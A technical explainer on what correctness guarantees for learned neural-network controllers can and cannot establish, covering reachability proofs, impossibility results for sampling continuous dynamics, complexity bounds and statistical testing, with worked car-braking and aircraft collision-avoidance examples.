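# Correctness guarantees for learned control of continuous-state systems

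## What a correctness guarantee for a learned controller says

A controller is a rule that takes measurements of a machine's current condition and returns a command, such as how hard a car should brake or how sharply an aircraft should turn. For a long time, engineers wrote these rules by hand, starting from the equations of motion. Over the past decade or so, they have increasingly let a computer find the rule by trial and error. The result is often a neural network, a function with thousands or more adjustable numbers that nobody can check by reading it. A correctness guarantee for such a controller is a precise statement about how the machine will behave under it, plus an argument that the statement is true. Control theorists and researchers in machine learning and formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves things about programs) have all built such arguments, but they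 differ a good deal over what the arguments may assume.

### A car, an obstacle and some vocabulary

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment. An *action* is what the controller can set at that moment, and the *dynamics* are the law that gives the next state. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes this law as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the action and wₖ is noise. The survey covers both control engineering and machine learning, which use different terms for the same problem. Control engineers speak of inputs, controllers and costs, while machine-learning researchers speak of actions, policies and rewards, a reward being a cost with its sign flipped.

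*Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, gives a simple example of a cyber-physical system (CPS), a machine in which software controls physical motion. A car at position p drives with speed v along a straight road toward a stationary obstacle at o. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses either to accelerate at rate A or to brake at rate B. Between choices, the car's motion follows p′ = v and v′ = a + d, where a is either A or −B and d is a disturbance from, for example, wind, slope or worn brakes. The disturbance can take any value between two fixed bounds, and the upper bound is less than B, so braking always slows the car.

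Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. With no disturbance, the car travels 10.25 m before the next decision if it accelerates and 9.375 m if it brakes. These positions differ by less than a metre, but its speed is 21 m/s after accelerating and 17.5 m/s after braking. A few seconds later, that difference in speed can determine whether the car stops within the available distance.

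The controller reads the state and acts, the car moves, and the controller reads the new state. This cycle is called the *closed loop*. It is a *hybrid system* because it combines discrete decisions, made every half second, with continuous motion described by differential equations.

### How trial and error produces a controller

In reinforcement learning, the usual method for learning such a rule, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. For the car, a designer might give one point per metre of progress and subtract a large penalty for a collision. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes the core of the method as trying an action, observing how the whole sequence of actions turned out, and then raising the probability of the actions that have mostly led to good outcomes. Over many approaches to the obstacle, the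 controller tends towards the behaviour that collects the most reward in the long run. The method requires no equations, only a black box that the program can run and observe, such as a simulator.

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. It has the *Markov property*, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Fulton and Platzer point out that without some such assumption, the way a system responded to an action yesterday would be no evidence of how it will respond tomorrow. Since position and speed are real numbers, the learned policy cannot be a finite table with a row for each state, so it is usually a neural network. Most guarantees apply to the network after training has stopped. Brunke and colleagues also want guarantees during training, because a real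 robot can break while it learns.

### Four parts

"The car is safe" is not yet something anyone could prove. A provable claim has to fix a property, a set of starting states, a time horizon and a strength. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give a compact version for safety:

for all s₀ ∈ X₀ and all t ≥ 0, sₜ ∉ S_unsafe.

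Here X₀ is the set of starting states, sₜ is the state at time t, and S_unsafe is the set of unsafe states. For the car, these are the states with p ≥ o.

The property is a condition on the system's whole sequence of states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sequence a behaviour and uses temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually", to specify which behaviours are acceptable. "Always p < o" is a *safety property*. "Eventually the car stands within two metres of the stop line" is a goal to reach. Stability, a third kind of property, requires the state to stay near a desired value or return to it, as when a car returns to its cruising speed after a gust. Proving one of these properties does not prove the others. For example, a car that stops well before the stop line and never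 moves again satisfies "always p < o" but does not reach its goal.

Starting states matter because from some of them no controller can avoid a collision. At 20 m/s and 5 m from the obstacle, the car will hit it in about a quarter of a second whatever the controller does. A sensible guarantee therefore covers only the states that leave enough room to stop, which depends on the gap o − p, the speed and the brakes. A proof that covers one position and one speed is easy to get but nearly useless. Larger sets make the guarantee more useful but harder to prove. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, list the size of the input set among the main factors that increase the computation needed for exact verification.

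A safety guarantee may hold only up to a fixed time, called its horizon. If the car starts 45 m from the obstacle under a controller that never brakes, and there is no disturbance, it is still 24 m short after one second. A one-second safety guarantee therefore holds, even though the car crashes about one second later. Many verification tools compute a set that certainly contains every state the loop can reach after one step, then after two steps, and so on. Each step overestimates a little more, so the sets grow and may eventually reach the obstacle even if no real trajectory does. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that the resulting guarantees last for seconds rather than minutes or hours, whereas the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. A guarantee with an unlimited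 horizon needs a different kind of argument, typically one that finds a set of states that contains no bad state and that the loop never leaves.

Guarantees also differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that the system satisfies in every case, those it satisfies with at least probability p, and those that training merely encourages through a penalty. Only the first two are guarantees in any useful sense. Fulton and Platzer argue for covering every possible value of the disturbance d unless a probabilistic answer is good enough, because a disturbance with only a 5% chance may still occur at some point in a long drive. The strength of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on the period its probability covers. In Brunke and colleagues, the probabilistic constraint applies to each time step. If each half-second decision is safe with probability 99.9%, and failures are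 independent, the chance of at least one failure in a minute of driving is about 11%.

### Why a high average reward does not count

A high average reward fixes none of the four. A controller that earns 10 points on 999 of 1,000 approaches and crashes on the other, scoring −100, averages 9.89. A controller that earns 9 points every time and never crashes has a lower average, so a learner that maximises reward will select the first. A large enough crash penalty would reverse this ranking, but the score would still be an average over the starting states and disturbances that the trials happened to include. Manganaris and colleagues add the problem of reward hacking, in which the learner scores well without doing what the designer intended.

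A common repair is to track costs separately and cap their expected total, but *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) points out that such a cap constrains the probability of reaching an unsafe region only indirectly. Suppose each time step in the unsafe region costs 1 and the cap is 0.1. A controller that enters the region on 10% of its runs, for one step each time, meets the cap. A controller that enters on 1% of its runs and stays for ten steps has the same expected cost, although it is only a tenth as likely to enter the region.

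ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Its designers proposed compressing its very large lookup table into 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backwards from near-collisions to see whether any legitimate starting state led to them. They usually found such a state in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. The usual risk score compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, so a system can score well and still create collisions that would not have happened without it. Random simulation rarely found these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained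 about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

### The network alone and the closed loop

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a single use of the network. The analyst chooses a set of inputs and proves that none of them produces a forbidden output. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a small error of the true one. They regard this step-wise verification as the most mature part of the field, and it needs no model of the environment.

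A claim about network outputs supports a claim about collisions only if a separate argument about the motion shows which outputs are safe in which states. For example, one could prove that the car's network always brakes when the gap is below 30 m, but whether 30 m is enough depends on the speed and the brakes, and the network's weights contain no information about either. Similarly, researchers routinely verify that ACAS Xu's networks command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. But in one of the encounters that Bak and Tran found, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, and the slow aircraft still could not get out of the way. Small errors can also accumulate, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that tolerates noise at every single step may still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

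### The model and the machine

Even a closed-loop proof applies only to a model of the real system. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) list the inputs to formal verification as a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be verified. Verification gives a yes-or-no answer relative to those inputs. They suspect it may be impossible even to list all the variables that an environment model should contain for an autonomous vehicle in rush-hour traffic.

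In the car example, the model assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s², plus or minus the disturbance d. If d can reach 1 m/s², a proof covers brakes as weak as 4 m/s². On ice where the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², the car may hit the obstacle even though the theorem is still true. Widening the bounds on d makes the model cover more real conditions, but the car then has to drive more conservatively.

A failure found in an idealised model reveals much more about real aircraft than a proof of safety in the same model would. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. The near-collisions they found are damning because the system failed even under these favourable conditions. They did obtain one proof of safety, after restricting the controlled aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes,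 and it applies to a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before the networks run. They acknowledge that it does not imply the original system is safe.

### What a guarantee can rest on

Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. Researchers in the field accept this but disagree about which assumptions to make.

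Some researchers accept a guarantee that allows a small chance of failure. They test the controller on many sampled cases and use statistics to bound the probability that it will fail on a new one. This method requires little knowledge of the machine, but the new cases must resemble the sampled ones, and the method cannot rule out failure entirely.

Others assume that the unknown dynamics are smooth, or that their equations have a known form with unknown coefficients. Smoothness here means that the dynamics have a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L times r. Under either assumption, each trial also gives information about states that nobody tried.

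A third group writes the dynamics as an explicit white-box model, which can be reasoned about mathematically, and proves which actions are safe before letting a learner choose among them. Platzer, who belongs to this group, holds that guarantees require a white-box model even when the learner runs only a simulator.

The remaining approach trains a *certificate* together with the controller. A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies inequalities which imply the desired property. Any training method is acceptable, provided that an independent check afterwards confirms the inequalities. That check still requires the dynamics, or a model and a bound on how far the true dynamics can differ from it.

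## Why trials can settle a finite system but not a continuous one

Each of these approaches supplements trials with extra assumptions. A system with finitely many states and actions needs very few. If it has the Markov property, a learner can provably find the best controller by trial and error alone, given enough trials. The proof does not apply to a car, whose state is continuous, and the reason it fails shows what the extra assumptions must supply.

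### What the Markov property supplies

Suppose the car brakes from 20 m/s on Monday and stops after 40 m. Under the Markov property, two trials that start in the same state with the same action are draws from the same distribution, whatever happened before them, so Monday's result is evidence about Tuesday's braking. A learner can therefore pool such trials and estimate the probability of each outcome as the fraction of trials in which it occurred.

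Whether a system has the property depends on which numbers the designer includes in the state. Suppose a car's brakes slow it at 5 m/s² when they are cool, but at only 3 m/s² when they have overheated on a long descent. From 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop with cool brakes and about 67 m with hot ones. If the state contains only position and speed, the learner cannot tell the two situations apart. After 1,000 trial stops with cool brakes, or even 2,000, the data indicate that a gap of 45 m is enough. Near the bottom of a mountain road, with hot brakes, the car then reaches the same recorded state, takes the same action and hits the obstacle.

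Including some hot-brake trials is only a partial fix. If a tenth of the trial stops used hot brakes, the learner would estimate a 10% chance of overshooting at every stop, regardless of what happened at the stop before. On a real descent, overshoots happen in succession, because brakes that were hot at the last bend are still hot at the next. The proper fix is to measure the brake temperature and add it to the state. That restores the Markov property with respect to temperature, but the state now has three numbers instead of two, so the learner has many more states to try. The designer may also have missed some other variable, such as tyre wear.

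### What trials achieve with finitely many states

The best-known result of this kind concerns Q-learning, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, considered a world with finitely many states and actions. The learner keeps a table with one entry Q(x, a) for every pair of a state x and an action a. The entry estimates the total reward that follows from taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards, where a reward k steps in the future counts only γᵏ times its value, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. After each trial, which yields a reward r and a next state y, the learner changes a single entry:

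Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ · max_b Q(y, b)].

The number α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an entry of 4 rises to 4.6 if the trial gave a reward of 1 and the best entry at the next state is 10.

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its true value with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and, for each state-action pair, the learning rates have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum. Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions on the sums. The learning rates can have an infinite sum only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition of the theorem and admit that it is strong, but they add that in a world with random outcomes, no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy under a weaker condition.

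The convergence proof for Q-learning shows why every state-action pair must be tried indefinitely. It represents each trial as a card, stacks the cards in order, and defines an artificial Markov process that replays the deck. To take action a in state x, the process discards cards from the top until it finds one with that pair, then tosses a coin, biased according to the learning rate, to decide whether to use the card or keep looking. If it uses the card, it collects the reward written there and moves to the card's next state, with only the cards below left in play. The entries of the Q-table are exactly the optimal values for this process. As the deck grows, the process's probabilities approach those of the real system, but only if the deck keeps gaining cards for every pair.

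Convergence in the limit sets no date by which the policy is good. Sample bounds do, and Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved a sharp one for perhaps the most obvious method. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the learner runs a simulator the same number of times from every pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and then computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the best achievable total reward from every starting state, if the total number of samples is about

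S · A · 37² · log(16SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²).

If the car had only 100 possible positions, 100 possible speeds and two actions, there would be 20,000 state-action pairs. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21 million samples per pair. The constant 37² is probably larger than necessary, so this figure is better read as an upper bound than as a prediction. The factor S · A matters more here, because doubling the number of positions and the number of speeds quadruples the number of pairs and requires about 4.35 times as many samples in total.

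A better method would not avoid this growth. Zurek and Chen prove a lower bound of the same form for all methods that fix the number of samples per pair in advance, and they cite an earlier bound, also proportional to S · A, for methods that choose each sample based on the previous ones. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that even in finite problems, the reward a learner forgoes while learning must grow at least with the square root of the number of pairs, and concludes that large or continuous domains need additional structural assumptions.

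These theorems are about expected reward, which is a poor stand-in for safety. But trials can also settle whether a finite system is safe if it has no randomness. One trial of each pair gives the complete transition table, and a program can then check whether any path from any starting state leads to a bad state. A simulator can do this for the 20,000-pair car in an afternoon, and the answer holds for an unlimited horizon. Trials settle less when outcomes are random, because they can show that a transition is rare but not that it is impossible.

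### More states than experiments

Real positions and speeds are not limited to 100 values each. Platzer points out that in a continuous system, even a countably infinite number of experiments would not be enough to try all actions in all states. A set is countable if its members can be arranged in a list, even one that never ends. Any series of trials is such a list. Georg Cantor's argument shows that the speeds between 20 and 21 m/s are not countable. Given any list of them, one can construct a speed in that range whose first decimal differs from that of the first speed on the list, whose second decimal differs from that of the second speed, and so on. The new decimals should avoid 0 and 9, because a number ending in endless 0s can also be written with endless 9s. The constructed speed then differs from every speed on the list.

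The condition for Q-learning therefore fails, because it requires infinitely many trials of every state-action pair and almost every pair receives none. If the starting speed of the next drive varies continuously, the chance that it exactly equals a speed from an earlier trial is zero. The Markov property lets a learner pool trials from the same state, but here no two trials start in the same state.

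A neural network in place of the table gives some output for untried states, but the theorem no longer applies. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a look-up table. More than thirty years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case among the main weaknesses of reinforcement learning. It adds that the algorithms can settle on a suboptimal policy without any diagnostic sign.

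A digital sensor reports only finitely many values, but there can still be too many to try in practice. Two 32-bit readings have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and trying each once at 1,000 trials a second would take some 585 million years. Rounding also damages the Markov property, because many different true states share one reading and do not all have the same future.

A better reply to Platzer's argument uses continuity. Suppose the law giving the next state is continuous and free of noise. The fractions are countable, so an endless sequence of trials could test every fractional state. They are also dense, meaning that every interval contains some of them, so any other state x is the limit of a sequence of fractions. By continuity, the results at those fractions converge to the result at x. Countably many trials therefore determine the dynamics at every state. The obstacle for continuous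 dynamics is that a learner must stop after finitely many trials, rather than the number of states itself.

If some state leads strictly beyond the permitted limit, then by continuity so does every state in a small interval around it. A dense sequence of trials will eventually test a state in that interval and reveal that the system is unsafe, but nobody can say when. A safe system passes every trial, but passing every trial so far doesn't prove that a system is safe, because an unsafe interval may lie between the tested states.

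*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier algorithms for continuous systems that assume a Lipschitz constant exists, without knowing its value, eventually become correct but give no bound on their error at any particular time. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a system in which the probability of reaching a target rises and falls periodically with the starting state. For any finite set of samples, one can choose the period so that every sampled state reaches the target with certainty, so the samples give no information about the states in between. The paper compares this to sampling a sound wave, where evenly spaced measurements determine the wave only if one already knows the highest frequency it contains.

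### Eleven tests that prove nothing

The same thing happens in an example small enough to check by hand, where the state is a single number x between 0 and 1 and the next state must never exceed 0.9. An engineer tests the closed loop at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and measures next states of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 0.5. All eleven results fit the law x/2, and the largest is far below the limit.

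They fit another law equally well:

g(x) = x/2 + 0.7 sin²(10πx).

The sine is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so the second term is zero there too. That term's slope, 7π sin(20πx), is also zero at those points. The two laws therefore have the same value and slope at all eleven tests, although they differ greatly between tests. Measuring the slopes as well would not have helped an engineer tell the laws apart.

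| Present state x | Next state under x/2 | Next state under g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (tested) | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.525 | 0.2625 | 0.6125 |
| 0.550 | 0.2750 | 0.9750 |
| 0.575 | 0.2875 | 0.6375 |
| 0.600 (tested) | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |

Under g, about 18% of all starting states lead above 0.9. Eleven tests at random points would have had a nearly 90% chance of hitting at least one of them, so the even spacing was unlucky here. But for any finite set of tests, random or not, there is a rival whose bad regions contain none of the tested points. Adding tests halfway between the first eleven eliminates g but leaves x/2 + 0.7 sin²(20πx), which sends 0.525 to 0.9625. Each such refinement forces the remaining rivals of this kind to be steeper. Testing at a million equal steps leaves a rival with a million humps and slopes above two million, compared with about 22 for g. Ruling out such a slope requires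 knowledge that the tests do not provide.

Dismissing all these rivals as unphysical is reasonable for the motion of a car under a fixed action, but not for the closed loop, which also contains the controller. A network might accelerate at one speed and brake at a speed only slightly higher, and a loop with such a switch is not continuous. ACAS Xu has this structure because its networks choose among a few turn advisories.

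### The theorem of Platzer and Clarke

The eleven-point example depends on a particular set of tests, but Platzer and Clarke proved that no procedure for choosing the tests would do better. Their 2007 paper, *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*, concerns a basic operation in verifying hybrid systems. The operation computes the *image* of a set of states, meaning all the states the system can reach from that set in one step, and checks whether the image touches the bad set. A full verification repeats this operation many times, but the theorem concerns a single step of continuous motion.

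The verifying program receives the motion as a function φ that it can evaluate, but not as a formula. It can obtain the value of φ at any point to any precision, along with derivatives of any order. It must determine whether the image of φ keeps a margin ε from the bad set.

Platzer and Clarke show that no program that relies on evaluations at individual points can even *semidecide* this problem. A semidecision procedure must stop and answer "safe" whenever the system is safe, and it must never give that answer for an unsafe system. Unlike a decision procedure, it may run forever when the system is unsafe.

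The proof takes one dimension, with states between 0 and 1, and counts every outcome of ε or more as bad. Suppose that a correct program exists, and run it on the function that is zero everywhere. That system is safe, so after some finite time the program stops and answers "safe". By then it has evaluated φ at finitely many points x₁, …, x_N, and there is a highest order of derivative, J, that it has requested. Every answer it received was zero. Now choose a point z between 0 and 1 that the program did not evaluate, and define

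p(x) = (x − x₁)ᴶ⁺¹ · (x − x₂)ᴶ⁺¹ ⋯ (x − x_N)ᴶ⁺¹ and g(x) = 2ε · p(x)/p(z).

At each of the evaluated points, g and all its derivatives up to order J are zero. At z, g equals 2ε, which is bad. If the program runs on g instead, it receives the same answers, evaluates the same points in the same order, and again outputs "safe", which is now wrong. This holds even if the program chooses each point based on earlier answers, because those answers are identical in both runs.

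This is also why measuring derivatives does not help. A derivative at a point describes the function only near that point, so a finite number of derivatives still leaves room for a polynomial that is flat at every tested point and steep elsewhere. Measuring more derivatives only raises the exponent J + 1 in that polynomial. A wide margin does not help either, because scaling the polynomial gives a function that matches every test and still overshoots by any chosen amount. More computing power does not help because, according to Platzer and Clarke, the argument applies to any machine that makes finitely many evaluations in a bounded time, including an idealised one that handles real numbers exactly.

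The theorem holds even if the program knows that φ is a polynomial with rational coefficients. Every polynomial has a Lipschitz constant on the interval from 0 to 1, but the program does not know the constant's value or the polynomial's degree, and Platzer and Clarke stress that knowing only that a bound exists is not enough. If the program is given the polynomial's formula, the same question is decidable, by Alfred Tarski's theorem on the arithmetic of real numbers. In the eleven-point example, the formula x/2 lets us settle the question in one line, since x ≤ 1 implies x/2 ≤ 0.5.

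A trial on a real machine gives less information than the evaluations in the theorem, because the measurement is noisy, the car never starts in exactly the intended state, and no instrument measures the hundredth derivative of its motion. The negative result therefore also applies to learning from trials. Platzer and Clarke also identify two kinds of extra knowledge that would help. A known bound on the derivative makes the problem computable, and a guarantee that steep motions are improbable makes a fine enough grid reliable with high probability.

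Platzer and Clarke's case study shows a milder form of the difficulty in an actual design. In a roundabout manoeuvre, which is meant to prevent collisions, two aircraft that come too close each turn onto a circular path and later return to their original directions. Earlier researchers had verified versions in which the flight paths started at right angles. Platzer and Clarke allowed other angles and required the aircraft to stay 5 miles apart. After three refinements of its grid, their program found encounters in which the aircraft came within about 0.0016 miles of each other, or less than three metres. The earlier results were correct for the cases they covered but did not extend to neighbouring ones.

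### Counting the trials

Testing a very fine grid might still be good enough in practice, even though it proves nothing about the points between, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, a car's state might consist of its gap to the vehicle ahead, its own speed, the other vehicle's speed and its brake temperature. If the controller sets an acceleration and a steering angle, there are six dimensions in total. With 100 values in each, there are 100⁶ = 10¹² combinations. A simulator that tries 1,000 of them a second needs 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to try each one once.

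A thousand simulators in parallel would finish in about 12 days, so this number of trials is feasible. But including the road's slope and wetness multiplies the number by 10,000, and the same simulators would then need more than 300 years. A finer grid has a similar effect. Mathematicians measure the size of a space by its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius σ that together contain it. In d dimensions this number typically grows like σ⁻ᵈ, so halving the radius in six dimensions takes about 64 times as many balls. If outcomes are random, each combination also needs more than one trial.

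Real systems reach this size. ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, uses a policy that covers half a trillion separate regions of the state space, according to Platzer. He thinks verifying a hybrid-system model of it would have been completely infeasible without symbolic reasoning, which handles many regions at once.

### Smoothness does not remove the growth

The grid above uses no information about how quickly outcomes change from one state to the next. A learner that knew the dynamics were smooth could skip many of the trials. However, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, showed that for an important class of problems it could not skip enough of them to avoid exponential growth.

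Dynamic programming computes, for every state x, the lowest expected total cost J*(x) that any controller can achieve from there. This function satisfies the equation

J*(x) = min over u of [ g(x, u) + γ ∫ J*(y) P(y | x, u) dy ],

where u is the action, g is now the immediate cost, γ is the discount factor, and P(y | x, u) is the probability density of the next state y. Once J* is known, an optimal controller follows by choosing the minimising action in each state. Chow and Tsitsiklis take a state with n dimensions and an action with m dimensions, all running from 0 to 1. They assume that both g and P have a Lipschitz constant K, which the algorithm may use. The algorithm submits combinations of y, x and u, receives the exact cost and density for each, and must compute J* to within ε everywhere. In the worst case, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to

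(1 / ((1 − γ)² ε))²ⁿ⁺ᵐ.

The exponent is the number of dimensions in a query: n for the present state, n for the next state and m for the action. For the car with four state dimensions and two action dimensions, it is 10, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of queries by 1,024. If the system also satisfies a mixing condition, under which the influence of the starting state fades quickly, the formula contains 1 − γ instead of (1 − γ)², but the exponent stays the same.

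The proof again constructs a rival system that matches the original at every queried point, but this rival must also satisfy the Lipschitz bound. In the version with mixing, the original system jumps to a uniformly random next state whatever the action, and the cost is the first coordinate of the state. The proof divides the space of queries into cubes of side δ. If the algorithm makes too few queries, many of these cubes contain none. To build the rival, the proof adds a pyramid of height δ/2 to the density in some empty cubes where the next state has low cost, and subtracts an equal pyramid in others where it has high cost. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the sides of the pyramids are no steeper than the Lipschitz constant allows.

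The pyramids are tiny but numerous, and together they lower the expected cost of the next step by an amount proportional to δ. Over the discounted future, this accumulates to an amount proportional to δ/(1 − γ). If that total exceeds 2ε, no single answer can be within ε of the correct one for both systems. The algorithm must therefore examine cubes with sides no longer than about (1 − γ)ε, and the number of such cubes gives the bound. Known grid methods match this bound up to constant factors, so no method of choosing queries is substantially better than a grid for this class of problems.

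Unlike in the setting of Platzer and Clarke's theorem, finitely many queries suffice when a Lipschitz constant is known, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect bounds on higher derivatives to lower the exponent, though they did not prove this.

The bound applies to the worst problem in the class, and a particular car may be much easier to control. The theorem is also about computing J*, not finding a good controller. The original paper claimed in a remark that the bound extends to near-optimal controllers. In an erratum, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew their short argument for that claim as insufficient, but maintained that the claim is most likely true.

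*An Empirical Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Continuous MDPs* (2017) gives more favourable sample bounds, in which the dimension of the state space does not appear. The bounds concern the average error over states, and the accuracy depends on how well a chosen family of functions can represent the solution. The improvement presumably comes from drawing next states at random instead of querying a density, and from having a family of functions that fits, which is a further assumption about the system. Using average error cannot fully explain it, because Chow and Tsitsiklis show that their lower bound also holds for average error. The work of sampling the states still depends on the dimension. A small average error is also not enough for a safety guarantee, since the estimate could be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in the few states from which the car crashes.

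## The case for accepting a bounded chance of failure

Trying every point on the car's coarse six-dimensional grid took 10¹² trials. Showing that a finished controller fails on fewer than one drive in a thousand takes about 13,800 randomly chosen drives, and the number would be the same if the car's state had sixty dimensions. Random testing needs fewer trials because it supports a weaker claim. It shows only that an unsafe drive is improbable, not that every drive is safe.

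Statistical guarantees suit learned controllers well because nobody has to write down equations of motion or look inside the network, and the dynamics may be steep or even discontinuous. Engineers can treat the car, the road and the network as one black box, provided they can run it many times and tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Exact proofs scale badly by comparison. Even proving that a network's outputs are acceptable for a whole set of inputs is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend statistical methods as the practical alternative for systems with large learned components.

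### Clean runs of a finished controller

Suppose the engineer freezes the controller and carries out N independent drives, each with a random starting state and random disturbances. Let p be the unknown probability that a drive is unsafe, called the violation probability. If p were greater than some limit ε, the chance of N safe drives in a row would be (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer therefore chooses N large enough that

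(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which means N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)), or roughly ln(1/β)/ε.

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13,809 drives. The derivation assumes only that the drives are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, so it applies to any controller and any number of dimensions.

The confidence, 1 − β, describes the test. A controller with a violation probability above 0.001 would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The confidence is not the probability that a controller that passed is good, because that also depends on how often engineers submit bad controllers for testing.

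| Violation probability below | Clean runs at 95% confidence | At 99.9% | At 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 690,773 | 1,381,545 |

Raising the confidence level from 99.9% to 1 − 10⁻⁶ only doubles the number of runs needed, but guaranteeing a violation probability ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs.

The controller fails the test if even one drive is unsafe. The engineer could plan to allow one failure, which would raise the number of drives required to about 16,700, but must decide this before seeing the results. If the engineer repairs the controller after a failure, the old drives cannot count towards the new version's test, because their results influenced the repair.

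### Fitting the design to the samples

Reusing data in this way requires more drives. If an engineer tries 1,000 controllers on the same drives and keeps one that passes, the chance that some bad controller passes is up to 1,000 times larger. Dividing β by 1,000 compensates for this and raises the number of drives needed from 13,809 to about 20,700. This correction fails for a design with continuously adjustable parameters, because there are infinitely many candidate controllers.

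The scenario approach handles that case. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, set it out as an optimisation problem. The engineer wants to choose a list of design numbers d that makes μ as small as possible, subject to

h(x, d) ≤ μ for every state x.

Here h measures how badly design d misses its requirement in state x. The requirement might be one of the inequalities in a certificate. Nobody can impose the requirement at infinitely many states, so the engineer draws N states at random, runs the system for one step from each, and imposes it only at those N states.

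An example with one adjustable number shows why this works. Suppose an engineer wants the shortest gap in which the car can stop from 20 m/s, makes N random trial stops, and takes the longest distance observed. Let q be the distance that exactly 0.1% of stops exceed. The chosen gap is shorter than q only if every trial stop was shorter than q, which has probability 0.999ᴺ. This is the same formula as for clean runs, so 13,809 stops are enough to bring that probability below one in a million.

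For k adjustable numbers, including μ, Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that N samples are enough if

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The theorem requires h to be convex in d, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which an optimiser could get stuck. The left side is the probability of at most k − 1 failures in N runs that each fail with probability ε. Fitting ten numbers to the data therefore costs as much as testing a fixed controller while tolerating nine failures. The reason is that in a convex problem with ten variables, at most ten samples can be essential to the solution, in the sense that removing one would change it. The others act as tests that the solution passed.

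Samari and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + k).

For ten variables, with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 2,000 × (13.8155 + 10), or 47,631 samples. The exact formula gives only about 32,700. Samari and colleagues note that the result is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, a type Leslie Valiant introduced into learning theory in 1984. "Probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the permitted violation probability.

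The state's dimension does not appear in these formulas, but it can raise the number of samples required by increasing k. A polynomial of degree four in six state variables has 210 coefficients, and with μ included the simple condition requires about 450,000 samples, still far below 10¹². A neural network has many more adjustable numbers and is not convex in them, so networks, including the neural certificates of a later section, need a different approach. The easiest is to train the network by any method, freeze it, and test it on only 13,809 fresh runs.

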